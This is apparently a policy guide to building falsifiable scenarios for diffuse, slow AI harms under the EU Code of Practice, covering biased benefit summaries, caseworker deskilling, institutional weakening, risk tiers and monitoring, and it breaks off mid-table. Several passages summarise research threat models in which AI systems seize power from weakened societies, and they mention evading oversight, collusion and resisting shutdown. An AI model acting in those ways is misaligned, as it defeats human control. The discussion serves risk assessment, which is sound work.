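> A model summarises benefit applications for 400 offices. It omits a helpful detail in 2% of disabled applicants' files and 1% of other files. Because of a backlog, caseworkers often rely on the summary, and each year they wrongly refuse 1,400 applications from disabled people. The refusal letter doesn't mention the summary, so most people don't know what to challenge. Of the 420 who appeal, only 42 succeed, because the appeal staff read the same summary. Appeals take eight months, and about 40 people lose their homes in that time. The provider treats the harm as serious if the model omits helpful details at least 1.5 times as often for any group of applicants as for others, or if anyone is likely to suffer a loss that a later payment can't repair.

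The Council of Europe ranks possible responses in order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier situation, and compensate them. A model provider can reduce the omissions, link each sentence of a summary to the page it came from, and tell customers that appeal staff should work from the full file. It can't shorten the appeals or change the law on repayments. The offices are responsible for the letter to applicants, but the provider can supply wording that explains how they used the summary.

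### Can a score measure rights?

Many human rights lawyers and philosophers would object to scoring the severity of rights infringements with numbers. A right is supposed to protect a person even when infringing it would benefit many others, but adding up severity scores lets enough small benefits or inconveniences outweigh a disaster for one family.

The scores are also arbitrary, because an analyst can reverse the ranking of two harms by changing their point values, even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose the benefit offices cause a two-week delay for 20,000 people and the loss of a home for 40. If a delay counts as one point and a lost home as 100, the delays total 20,000 points and the lost homes 4,000, so the delays look five times as bad. If a lost home counts as 1,000 points instead, the lost homes total 40,000 and look twice as bad as the delays.

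The philosopher Kathleen Creel avoids adding up harms. As Hedden and Raghavan describe her argument, people whom a shared algorithm shuts out could reasonably reject the whole system if a feasible and cheap alternative would shut out fewer people, not just different ones. Her preferred alternative is for individual firms to randomise some of their decisions. That could make sense for choosing whom to interview, but would be a bad way to decide who receives a benefit, because entitled people would still lose it by chance.

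A defender of scoring can reply that nobody can investigate every possible harm at once, and that people who refuse to rank harms still do so, only less visibly. Courts also weigh most rights against other interests when deciding whether a restriction is proportionate, but they do so case by case and give reasons. The Council of Europe takes a middle position. It lets users combine the variables in a formula, a matrix or a set of rules, and suggests they consider grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many. It also asks them whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks and, separately, whether its use is incompatible with human rights.

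A provider can defensibly use scores to decide what to investigate first, but should not use a total score to decide that an infringement is acceptable. A safer approach is to report gravity, the number of people affected and reversibility separately, and to set a limit for grave and irreversible harm that no benefit elsewhere can offset. The Code allows this because it permits estimates of severity in words.

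The first DSA risk assessments, which the largest platforms published in late 2024, suggest that companies should not choose the limit alone. CDT pointed out that the reports focus on what users post, and this focus affects whose rights appear in them. A report about hateful posts covers the people other users attack, but it may leave out people whose harmless posts an automated filter keeps removing because they are written in a dialect.

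Academic critics see a similar difficulty in the DSA itself. Hacker and colleagues cite Griffin's argument that turning broad values into specific measures always involves normative choices, and power struggles between regulators, platforms, civil society and experts. They also note that it is often unclear whether a platform should assess its whole service, its recommendations or its advertising. An affected-person scenario can settle what to assess, because the writer follows one person to one decision and includes whatever contributed to it. It can't settle the normative choices, but it can make them easier to challenge if the provider publishes the limit it chose, the groups it compared and the views of the people it consulted.

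## Writing a scenario for slow, accumulating harm

Appeals against wrongly refused benefits work best when the appeal staff read the full file instead of the model's summary. But if they rely on summaries for years, some of them will lose the ability to assess a file without one. No single event causes the loss, so nobody has an incident to report. An accumulation scenario suits harm like this because it follows a quantity that changes slowly, through feedback, until it crosses a threshold.

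### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that someone could count on a given day, such as the number of caseworkers who can work without AI. Flows raise or lower the stock over time. Feedback occurs when the size of the stock affects its flows. Reinforcing feedback speeds up a change, for example when skilled staff become too scarce to teach others. Balancing feedback slows or reverses the change, for example when managers notice the shortage and pay for training. As in a shock scenario, the consequences become much worse once the stock crosses a threshold.

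Three slow harms could look like this in the terms of a scenario:

| Slow harm | Stock | What makes it worse | What makes it better | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human skill | Caseworkers who can assess a file without AI | Lack of practice | Training, regular days without AI | Too few to pay urgent benefits by hand during an outage |
| Dependence on few suppliers | Offices that could change to another model within three months | Data and working habits tied to one product | Contracts that require portable data, practice switches | So few that the supplier can change its terms without losing customers |
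| Weakening institutions | Public comments that an agency has not yet read | More submissions | More staff, better ways to sort comments | A backlog so long that comments arrive too late to affect decisions |

### When caseworkers forget how to work without AI

The numbers in this example are invented. All the caseworkers in the benefit offices can work without AI when the model arrives. Each year, 15% of those who have the skill lose it, and 3% of those without it regain it:

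next year's share = this year's share × 0.85 + (1 − this year's share) × 0.03

The offices need 40% of their caseworkers to have the skill so that they could keep urgent payments going by hand if the model failed for a week. The table compares three rates of retraining.

| End of year | 3% regain the skill | 6% regain it | 10% regain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 3 | 63% | 64% | 65% |
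| 5 | 48% | 51% | 54% |
| 6 | 42% | 46% | 51% |
| 7 | 37% | 42% | 48% |
| 8 | 34% | 39% | 46% |
| Long run | 17% | 29% | 40% |

At the original retraining rate of 3%, the share of caseworkers with the skill falls below 40% in year 7. Doubling the rate to 6% delays this by only one year, because there are few people to retrain in the early years. In year 3, for example, the extra training restores the skill to less than 1% of all caseworkers, while about 11% lose it.

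The share stops falling at r ÷ (0.15 + r), where r is the rate of retraining, because at that point as many people regain the skill as lose it. To keep the share at 40% or above, r has to be at least about 10%.

Preventing the loss works much better than repairing it. If regular days without AI halved the annual loss to 7.5%, the share would eventually settle at 29%, the same as with doubled retraining. But it wouldn't fall below 40% until year 17. A provider that compared only the long-run results would think the two remedies were equally good.

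#### Adding feedback

If the offices choose the 10% programme but the trainers are colleagues who still have the skill, the retraining rate falls in proportion to the share of caseworkers who are skilled. When half are skilled, only 5% of the others regain the skill each year. Under this programme, the skilled share drops below 40% in year 8 and keeps falling towards zero. The programme looked just large enough when the rate was fixed, but it fails here because losing skilled caseworkers also means losing trainers.

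Balancing feedback can have the opposite effect. If the offices test their staff every year and hire outside trainers once the share falls below 60%, they will act at the end of year 4. If the trainers raise retraining from 3% to 15%, the share settles at 50% and never falls to the threshold.

The choice of feedback therefore matters more to the result than whether retraining starts at 3% or 6%. It is also what people disagree about most when they discuss slow harm to society.

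### Seven ways institutions might weaken

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), describes government as a loop. Citizens send in demands and information, institutions process them, and the results go back to citizens, who can contest them. The draft identifies seven "failure modes" that could weaken this loop.

| Failure mode | How it could build up |
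|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people write and think with a few similar models, so public debate contains fewer ways of framing a problem |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember their users and aim to please them make existing views harder to revise |
| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap, plausible submissions exceed what officials can read, so agencies restrict access |
| Epistemic flood | Producing plausible content costs far less than checking it, so corrections come too late |
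| Unauditable authority | Unverifiable explanations, huge numbers of decisions and trade secrets together defeat appeals and audits |
| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy a model also take on its developer's values, because few can customise it |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less for work, taxes and military service, so they have less reason to respond to them |

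Congested bureaucracy is the easiest to turn into a stock-and-flow scenario. In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 comments a month and can read 11,000. If AI makes comments easier to write and the monthly number rises by 8%, there is no backlog. If it rises by 20%, a backlog grows by 1,000 a month and reaches 12,000 after a year, even if every comment is sincere and lawful. The agency might respond with longer forms or paid priority channels, which would shift influence towards people with the time and money to use them.

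This affects which remedies a provider should consider. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, congestion, the epistemic flood and power concentration would persist however well a model behaved, because they result from AI's low cost and large scale. The training that makes models safe and agreeable may contribute to homogenisation, reinforcement and normative centralisation. Better models could help more with unauditable authority, for instance if their explanations reliably matched how they reached a decision.

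Some of the evidence is more about institutions than AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local offices so many public records requests that Maricopa County had to move staff away from running elections. They did this without advanced AI, so the case shows how easily people can overload an office but not how much a model would add.

The first two failure modes also show how a slow scenario can become impossible to refute, since converging opinions look like homogenisation and diverging ones look like reinforcement. The draft's answer is that public arguments could become more uniform while private beliefs harden. That is possible, but a writer has to choose in advance which of the two to measure and which result would count against the scenario.

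### Lawful practices that add up

In its April 2026 analysis, Kommerskollegium focuses on how products influence their users. It distinguishes informational risks (what people see), cognitive risks (how they interpret it over time) and behavioural risks (what they choose to do). Each design decision may be lawful and commercially sensible. For example, an online shop learns that a customer responds to urgent "buy now, pay later" offers and shows her more of them, while long-term costs and quality reviews become less prominent. One offer does little harm, but years of them could change how a large part of the population spends its money.

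Kommerskollegium attributes the gap it sees in EU law to the law's focus on identifiable violations and victims. Even the Digital Services Act sets no enforceable threshold at which gradual damage requires action if nothing illegal has happened, and no authority has a clear mandate to deal with long-term effects on society. Kommerskollegium compares this to chemicals regulation, where early EU laws covered individual substances and later ones had to deal with repeated exposure to many substances at once.

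The comparison is a good one, but regulators have no test for lost autonomy equivalent to measuring a chemical in blood or water. Kommerskollegium accepts that researchers still dispute the size of effects such as filter bubbles, and that there is little systematic measurement of the effects on trade. Much of its strongest evidence comes from experiments on social media, including one with 61 million people, rather than from language models.

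Its distinction between two speeds of feedback can help a writer choose a scenario's time step. A recommendation system can respond to a click almost immediately, so a writer might need to model it day by day. A language model usually learns from its own effects only when developers train a later version on new data, so a year may be a more suitable step.

Kommerskollegium also says that language models give broadly similar answers to everyone, which makes false certainty a bigger concern than fragmentation. This seems too simple for assistants with long-term memory, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect to adapt increasingly to each user. A provider should check which description fits its own product, because that determines whether the scenario should focus on false certainty or fragmentation.

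### Could slow harm end in catastrophe?

Some researchers argue that slow harm could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "accumulative" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and social trust, until a fairly modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next and civilisation doesn't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the more usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which a very powerful AI system causes one abrupt disaster.

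The week-long outage in the benefit offices has the same structure on a tiny scale. It would be an inconvenience in year 5 but would stop urgent payments in year 8. If Kasirzadeh is right, work on ordinary social harms like discrimination and false information also reduces existential risk, although people often treat the two as separate subjects.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even without a final shock or a single breakthrough in AI. In this scenario, AI replaces human workers and decision-makers, produces more of the culture people consume, and runs a state that may be efficient but leaves little room for democratic participation. Each step follows from ordinary incentives, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

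Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes three claims: AI will cause several harms, these will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of its parts, and the total could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The most useful part for a scenario writer is his explanation of the interaction. Some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the others, in four ways:

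- Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest and weaken the state.
- Responding to one harm uses up the staff and money needed for others, much as Covid left the UK's health systems with little spare capacity.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the effects, so they have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are.

In a stock-and-flow model, society's capacity to respond would be a single stock that all the harms drain. Bales sees three ways that losing this capacity could lead to catastrophe. Power could become extremely concentrated, people could hand over control to AI because their competitors do, or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to stop them.

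He calls these routes speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to explore. He also bases his argument on several assumptions about the coming decades, including that no single actor dominates the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow.

A provider can use the mechanisms in these arguments, such as a shock that hits a weakened system, without deciding whether the arguments are right. Under the Code, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, a much lower threshold than the collapse of civilisation, so the provider can end its scenario at a consequence it can estimate.

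### Will societies adapt?

The strongest objection to these accounts is that people notice problems and respond to them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for using only reinforcing feedback, so that the societies they describe slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people act on how they interpret a technology and what they expect from it, so they may form movements, demand laws or refuse to use it long before the predicted harm arrives.

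This is a good objection to the accounts as forecasts, since a single balancing response was enough to change the outcome for the caseworkers. It is weaker against Bales, who says he leaves out both AI's benefits and interactions that would reduce harm, such as a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation. Jedlička isn't especially reassuring either, because he thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the prospect of advanced AI, not only from the technology itself.

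There is some evidence that institutions can adapt quickly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe Taiwan's response to advertisements that used deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations) of public figures. In 2024, Taiwan brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online groups, and a law based on their proposals passed with support from several parties. Impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

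Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that institutions took decades to adjust to earlier technologies such as the printing press, and may now have only years. The harm may also damage the capacity to adapt. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that when AI concentrates wealth, it also weakens the political organisations that would correct the problem. But their claim is conditional on the reinforcing dynamic holding, and the Taiwanese case suggests that it doesn't always.

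The two sides may be thinking of different harms. Fake advertisements were visible and had obvious victims, but nobody sees that a caseworker has lost a skill until she has to work without the model. Adaptation is therefore a much better reason to discount harms that people notice than those that show up only in a test.

#### Links without numbers

Another objection is that these accounts mostly assert the links between harms without measuring them. In Bales's example, disinformation disrupts society, the disruption increases unemployment, unemployment alienates people, and alienated people are more open to disinformation. Each link sounds plausible, but the total harm depends on how strong this loop is.

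Suppose the first round causes 10 units of harm. If each round causes half as much harm as the one before, the total approaches 20 units. If each causes 90% as much, the total approaches 100, and if each causes at least as much, the total grows without limit. Two people could therefore agree on every link in the scenario and still disagree about whether the total harm is minor or disastrous, because they make different assumptions about how much harm each round causes relative to the last.

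Thresholds have the same problem. Kasirzadeh suggests setting them using risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring, but leaves evaluating the threshold values to other work. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data collection.

Links that haven't been measured aren't necessarily weak. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the difficulty this creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. This is a reason to start measuring early, because the effort is small compared with the harm either mistake could do.

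### How the UK assesses chronic risks

The UK government assesses slow risks separately from emergencies. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, such as a major flood, which require an emergency response. For each, it describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of the event, and assesses how likely it is and how much damage it would do. In July 2025 the government published its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks, including the use and capability of AI and the dominance of a few global technology companies.

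The UK Government says conventional assessments of probability and impact work less well for chronic risks because these risks are systemic and enduring. An official can estimate the chance of a major flood next year and the damage it would cause. But it makes little sense to ask how likely a skills shortage is when it already exists, and its worst form may result from 15 years of small changes.

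The analysis uses three other methods:

- Officials review the literature on each risk and ask experts from government and universities to challenge their conclusions.
- They explore possible futures through existing government scenarios and workshops.
- They map which chronic and acute risks are most likely to affect each other.

The last of these matters because a chronic risk can make an emergency more likely or more serious, as antimicrobial resistance does with disease outbreaks. A provider could ask how each slow change would alter its shock scenarios.

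The UK Government also recommends an exercise for organisations. Participants choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random so that they notice unexpected connections, and write short scenarios about how these could combine. One example combines AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of cybersecurity workers. Participants then develop the most challenging scenario using a Futures Wheel, with rings for consequences two to three years ahead, three to five years ahead and five to 20 years ahead.

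Dating the rings improves on the ordinary wheel because it makes the writer say how fast each step happens. The exercise doesn't require a number or threshold, though, and the government says the analysis isn't about predicting the future. That is reasonable for a planning tool, but a provider that wants to use a scenario as evidence also has to say what would prove it wrong.

### Making a slow scenario falsifiable

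The claim "Caseworkers will gradually lose their skills" can never be proved wrong, because it sets no date for the loss. To make it testable, a writer needs an indicator with dates, a threshold and a rival explanation. A testable version for the benefit offices might read as follows, with invented dates and numbers.

> The offices introduce the model in March 2027. Each March, 200 randomly chosen caseworkers take a test in which they assess ten files without AI. If retraining stays at 3% a year, about 63% will pass in March 2030 and fewer than 40% in March 2034, when the offices could no longer keep urgent payments going by hand. If more than 70% pass in 2030, the scenario overestimates the loss. If the pass rate falls just as fast in offices that don't use the model, the model is probably not the cause.

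The first serious check comes after three years because an annual loss of 10% would be hard to distinguish from 15% in an earlier one. After one year, 90% of caseworkers would pass at the lower rate and 85% at the higher, and the margin of error with a sample of 200 is about five percentage points. After three years the figures would be 74% and 63%, with a margin of about seven points. The annual rate matters because at 10% the share who pass wouldn't fall below 40% until year 11.

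Staff turnover is the rival explanation. Experienced caseworkers may be retiring, and their replacements may never have learned to assess a complicated file. In that case, people who joined before 2027 should still pass, and the share who pass should also fall in offices without the model. The second comparison is impossible if every office adopts the model on the same day, so the provider should ask a few to wait or at least test their staff before the launch. An earlier test would also show whether all the caseworkers had the skill to begin with, which is unlikely.

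The same approach works for other slow harms. For dependence on suppliers, the indicator could be how many offices manage to switch to another model in an annual exercise, and the rival explanation could be that the other models are worse. For a congested agency, the indicator could be how many days pass before an official reads a comment, and the rival explanation could be budget cuts.

A published scenario may also change what it predicts, as Jedlička's argument about expectations suggests. If the offices read the forecast and expand their training, fewer caseworkers will lose the skill, and critics may say that the warning was false. If the forecast includes the condition "if retraining stays at 3%", the writer can respond by recalculating it. Raising retraining to 10% in March 2029 would increase the predicted share of caseworkers who pass in March 2034 from 37% to about 48%. If only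 37% pass despite the extra training, the writer was wrong about the training, the annual loss or both.

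## Turning scenarios into tests, estimates and decisions

The caseworkers' skills test takes years to produce a clear result, but a provider has to decide much sooner whether to release its model. The provider therefore needs to know which parts of a scenario it can test on the model now, which need field data, and which will remain a matter of judgement.

### Dividing up the work

Under Measure 3.2 of the Code, evaluations can cover a model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) and effects. The table uses these four categories to divide up the invented election scenario, in which chatbots and voting-advice apps recommend party B too often.

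| Part of the scenario | What a model test can measure | What needs field data | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recommends party B too often | Its recommendations to a fixed set of invented voters, compared with independent tools | Whether real users describe their views in the same way | Which tools count as fair |
| 20% of voters ask a chatbot or app | Nothing | Usage logs, customers' counts, surveys | How to allow for products the provider can't see |
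| A net 0% to 2% of users switch to party B | Changes of opinion in an experiment with volunteers | Surveys of users before and after a vote | How well the experiment predicts real votes |
| The harm is serious above 100,000 votes or five percentage points | Whether the skew exceeds five points | How close recent elections were | Where to set the two limits |

The scenario also determines how to run the test. Samwald and colleagues require evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. In this scenario, the skew comes from party B publishing more material online, so a test with web search switched off could miss it. A test in English could also miss it if the voters speak Polish. The provider should also test the versions that people use most. A small, cheap version may give most of the voting advice in a country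 even though a larger one gets more attention.

Appendix 3.4 gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. That is long enough to check the recommendations, but not to see whether a change of opinion lasts until an election. A provider can partly address this limitation by using field data from its previous model, or by releasing the new one to a limited group first and widening access as data comes in.

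### What public benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Using existing benchmarks would save a lot of work if they already measured what the scenarios need. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities from the Code that each one tests. They first compared the model's labels with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions and found good agreement (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

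They then grouped the labels under the Code's four specified risks:

| Specified risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | What most of these questions test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | False statements and discriminatory bias |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | Harmful use of capabilities, lawlessness |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness |
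| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Knowledge of ethical theories |

The 88.2% figure is very misleading. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the others were included because the researchers treated false statements and bias as parts of manipulation, and counted a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question as a false statement. The figure also counts some questions more than once because its categories overlap.

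Five items on the Code's lists had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication, automating AI research, colluding with other AI systems, and failing to coordinate with them. The last matters for infrastructure, where separate companies may all get the same advice to book a contractor on Tuesday morning. Prandi and colleagues also left out one of the Code's 14 capabilities, causing persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights, so their study can't show how well benchmarks cover it. A single benchmark supplied about 96% of the questions on bias. Its questions test for stereotypes in short, ambiguous situations, which is different from checking whether a summary leaves out part of a medical report.

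Six benchmarks are a small sample, and the study didn't count tests that companies design themselves or experiments with people, such as Google DeepMind's on manipulation. *Bench-2-CoP* found no coverage of self-replication or automated AI research, but the later *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has a chapter on each. Progress on evaluating manipulation is slower. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes this work as still at an early stage. For most diffuse harms, a provider will have to build its own test from the scenario.

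### The acceptance rule

Measure 4.1 requires a provider to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must include at least one that the model has not yet reached, and they must be "defined in terms of model capabilities", but a provider may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics.

Tiers that depend on capabilities alone fit diffuse harm badly, because the harm can grow with the number of users while capabilities stay the same. Suppose that a net 0.3% of a model's users switch to party B. With one million users, 3,000 votes move. If the model has ten million users by the next election, 30,000 votes move, but the model hasn't crossed any of these tiers.

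*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reviews more than 200 real incidents and concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. Hoffmann bases this on the many incidents that involved simple, single-purpose systems. That is a good reason not to ignore weaker systems, but it doesn't show that capabilities matter little among the most advanced general-purpose models, the only ones the safety and security chapter covers. Vanschoren argues more narrowly, and more relevantly here, that a model can look safe on general tests and still be risky because of its propensities, the setting in which people use it or the scale of its use.

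A provider may use acceptance criteria other than tiers if tiers are unsuitable for the risk and the risk isn't one of the four specified ones. A provider would identify an accidental skew in voting advice as a risk to democratic processes, which isn't one of the four, so it could base the criterion on the skew and the number of users. Harmful manipulation is a specified risk, so it must have tiers even though it also depends on reach.

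A provider can include reach as a metric in a manipulation tier, but it is better to have wide use lower the persuasion threshold than to make it a separate requirement. For example, the tier could begin at twice a leaflet's effect on opinions for a model with few political conversations, and at 1.2 times for one with more than a million a month. If the tier instead required both twice a leaflet's effect and a million political conversations a month, a very persuasive model with few users would escape it.

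Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They discussed such forecasts in March 2026, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. If a tier includes reach, the provider must forecast adoption as well as capabilities.

Finally, the provider must leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for later changes. In the election scenario, the limit on skew is five percentage points. If the test could be wrong by two points and the next update could add another point, the provider should act once the measured skew reaches two points.

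### What published frameworks do

Signatories set out their tiers in a safety framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels". To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities they require. It also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a level. If a model has reached none of the levels, Google considers its risk acceptable, because the model shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to the harm.

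This reasoning works well for weapons, since a model that gets the chemistry wrong can't help much. It doesn't hold for many diffuse harms, because a model needs no special skill at manipulation to recommend party B too often or leave a sentence out of a summary. Google says that its other responsibility practices address risks outside the framework, but a provider that used only this rule would accept both harms without assessing them.

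Google has a level for harmful manipulation, which it treats as a form of misuse. The level, introduced in September 2025, covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). That definition doesn't include a number for "substantially". Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level exploratory, and Google acknowledges that its risk assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

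METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a more measurable tier in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies. A model reaches the template's cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. An equivalent for a diffuse harm is hard to write because there is usually no task that a model has to complete before the harm occurs. METR warns that it doesn't always explain how to measure the tiers it describes.

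Limits on risks other than manipulation can also be vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that OpenAI make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable and externally enforceable.

### Estimating a risk without a probability

Nobody can give a defensible probability that voting advice will change the result of the next election. Measure 3.4 allows for this by permitting verbal scores, but readers learn little from a score of "moderate" unless the provider has defined it. The provider should write its definitions before seeing any test results, because it will otherwise be tempted to choose the word that permits the release.

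For the election scenario, the provider might rate the risk "high" if the model's skew exceeds five points and over a million voters consult it, "moderate" if only one of these is true, and "low" if neither is. If the skew exceeds five points but the provider doesn't know how many voters consult the model, it should write "unknown, at least moderate", because missing data isn't evidence of a low risk.

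A conditional estimate is often more useful than a score. The provider can't say how likely it is that ten million people will ask for voting advice, but it can say that if they did, and a net 2% of them switched, up to 200,000 votes would move. It can then track how many people ask. Conditional estimates also help signatories write the report they send to the AI Office before a release, which must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. One such condition is that more than ten million users ask for voting advice, which anyone with access to the logs can check.

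A second person should score the scenario independently using the same definitions. If one scorer chooses "low" and the other "high", they probably disagree about a specific assumption, such as whether voters check the advice elsewhere. The provider should report that disagreement instead of settling on "moderate".

### One model's share of a shared harm

Many diffuse harms come from several companies' models at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people ask one of three models for a voter registration deadline.

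| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 600 | 600 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Wrong answers if A's provider fixes its error | 0 | 600 | 800 | 1,400 |
| Wrong answers if A's provider withdraws it | – | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,500 |

Model A has 60% of the users but causes 30% of the wrong answers. If its provider withdrew it and its users moved to B and C in proportion to those models' current use, there would be 1,500 more wrong answers. A's provider could therefore claim that its model reduces the harm.

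That claim is true and is a good reason not to withdraw A, but the error is still worth fixing because that would prevent 600 wrong answers. The provider should report the 600 as its model's contribution and use the comparison with withdrawal only when deciding whether to withdraw the model. It can estimate the other models' error rates by asking them the same questions.

Providers can easily use comparisons with competitors as an excuse for inaction. When Google decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. If ten providers all reason this way about the same diffuse harm, none of them will act. Under the related "marginal-risk" clauses, a provider might change its safety approach because competitors are releasing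 unsafe models. According to CADE Project, the AI Office said at the signatories' meeting on 17 July 2026 that providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

Thresholds make attribution harder. In the infrastructure scenario, card payments fail if more than 30% of the electricity grid is down. Suppose three providers' models contain the same error, and each model plans maintenance for a fifth of the grid. Together they take down 60%. If any one provider had fixed its model, 40% would still have gone down, so each provider can truthfully say that payments would have failed even without its error.

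The usual test for causation gives the same odd result. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, count something as an AI harm only if it would not have happened had the AI system been absent or behaved differently. This test works for one system, but with three it has to apply to the group. The provider could report that its model is one of three that together cause the failure, and that at least two of them need fixing to prevent it. If the provider has to give a percentage, a third is a reasonable convention, though not a measurement, because the three contributions are identical.

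### Monitoring after release

Under Measure 3.5, providers keep gathering information once a model is on the market. The suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, regular conversations with affected people, support for outside research and log analysis that protects privacy. CADE reports that at the July meeting, the AI Office explained how analysis of real use can complement the tests before release. For diffuse harm, analyzing real use is often the only way to replace an assumed number of users with a real one. But logs don't cover what happens after the model produces its output, so they can show that a benefit office requested 1,000 summaries but not how many applicants it then refused.

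Incident reports are a poor substitute. Hoffmann and Frase's framework, developed at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates "harm events", which have happened, from "harm issues", which reasonably could have happened but didn't. Neither category describes a harm that continues at a steady rate, such as a 2% chance that a summary omits something important. An analyst could record each wrongful refusal as an event, but only if somebody noticed it.

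Hoffmann acknowledges that her study leaves out the effects of AI companions on relationships and of overreliance on AI in education because they rarely appear as individual incidents. Her data came from the AI Incident Database, which depends on journalism and so overrepresents striking cases. She suspects that it underrepresents "integration harm", an unintended result of using a system in a particular setting, and many diffuse harms arise this way.

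In an invented example from the benefit offices, the two kinds of monitoring give opposite results. Successful appeals fall from 42 one year to 20 the next, so the harm appears to have halved if only incidents are counted. But each year the provider also has someone compare 5,000 randomly chosen summaries with the full files, and the share with an important omission rises from 2% to 3%. The harm is growing, but fewer people are appealing. With a sample of only 1,000 files a year, a one-point rise could easily be due to chance.

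The provider should choose a rate to track, measure it the same way each year, and decide in advance what level would lead it to act. It should start tracking before anything goes wrong. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of it.

### The "similarly safe" exemption

A provider can avoid some of this work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk. It then doesn't have to get independent external evaluations of that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. It can also leave summaries of the model's report unpublished.

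A provider can claim the exemption in Appendix 2.2 only if it does not reasonably foresee any "materially different" scenario for the new model, so leaving a scenario unwritten makes the exemption easier to claim. Suppose a provider's only scenarios for harmful manipulation involve foreign agencies that write fake posts. Its new model writes posts no better than the old one, so the provider sees no difference. But the new model also remembers its users and talks to them about politics every day, and none of the provider's scenarios cover manipulation through such conversations.

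The other conditions offer some protection. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk, and it must have no known differences, for example in its propensities or affordances, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. Long-term memory might well be such a difference. But public benchmarks contain few questions on manipulation, so equal scores are weak evidence about that risk. The reference model also might not have been properly assessed, because a model that was on the market before the Code came out qualifies if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

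A large change in use should also count as a materially different scenario. If a new model is no more capable than the old one but costs a tenth as much, 400 benefit offices might adopt it even though only ten used the old one. Anyone reviewing a claim to the exemption should ask for both models' diffuse scenarios and check whether the number of users is the same.

### A reviewer's checklist

Here is an invented scenario that a provider might submit:

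> Malicious actors could use the model to spread misinformation, discriminate against vulnerable groups and erode trust in institutions. This could severely harm democracy.

Every statement in it is plausible, but nobody could use it to design a test or make a decision. It has all five defects below.

| Defect | How it shows | What to ask the provider |
|---|---|---|
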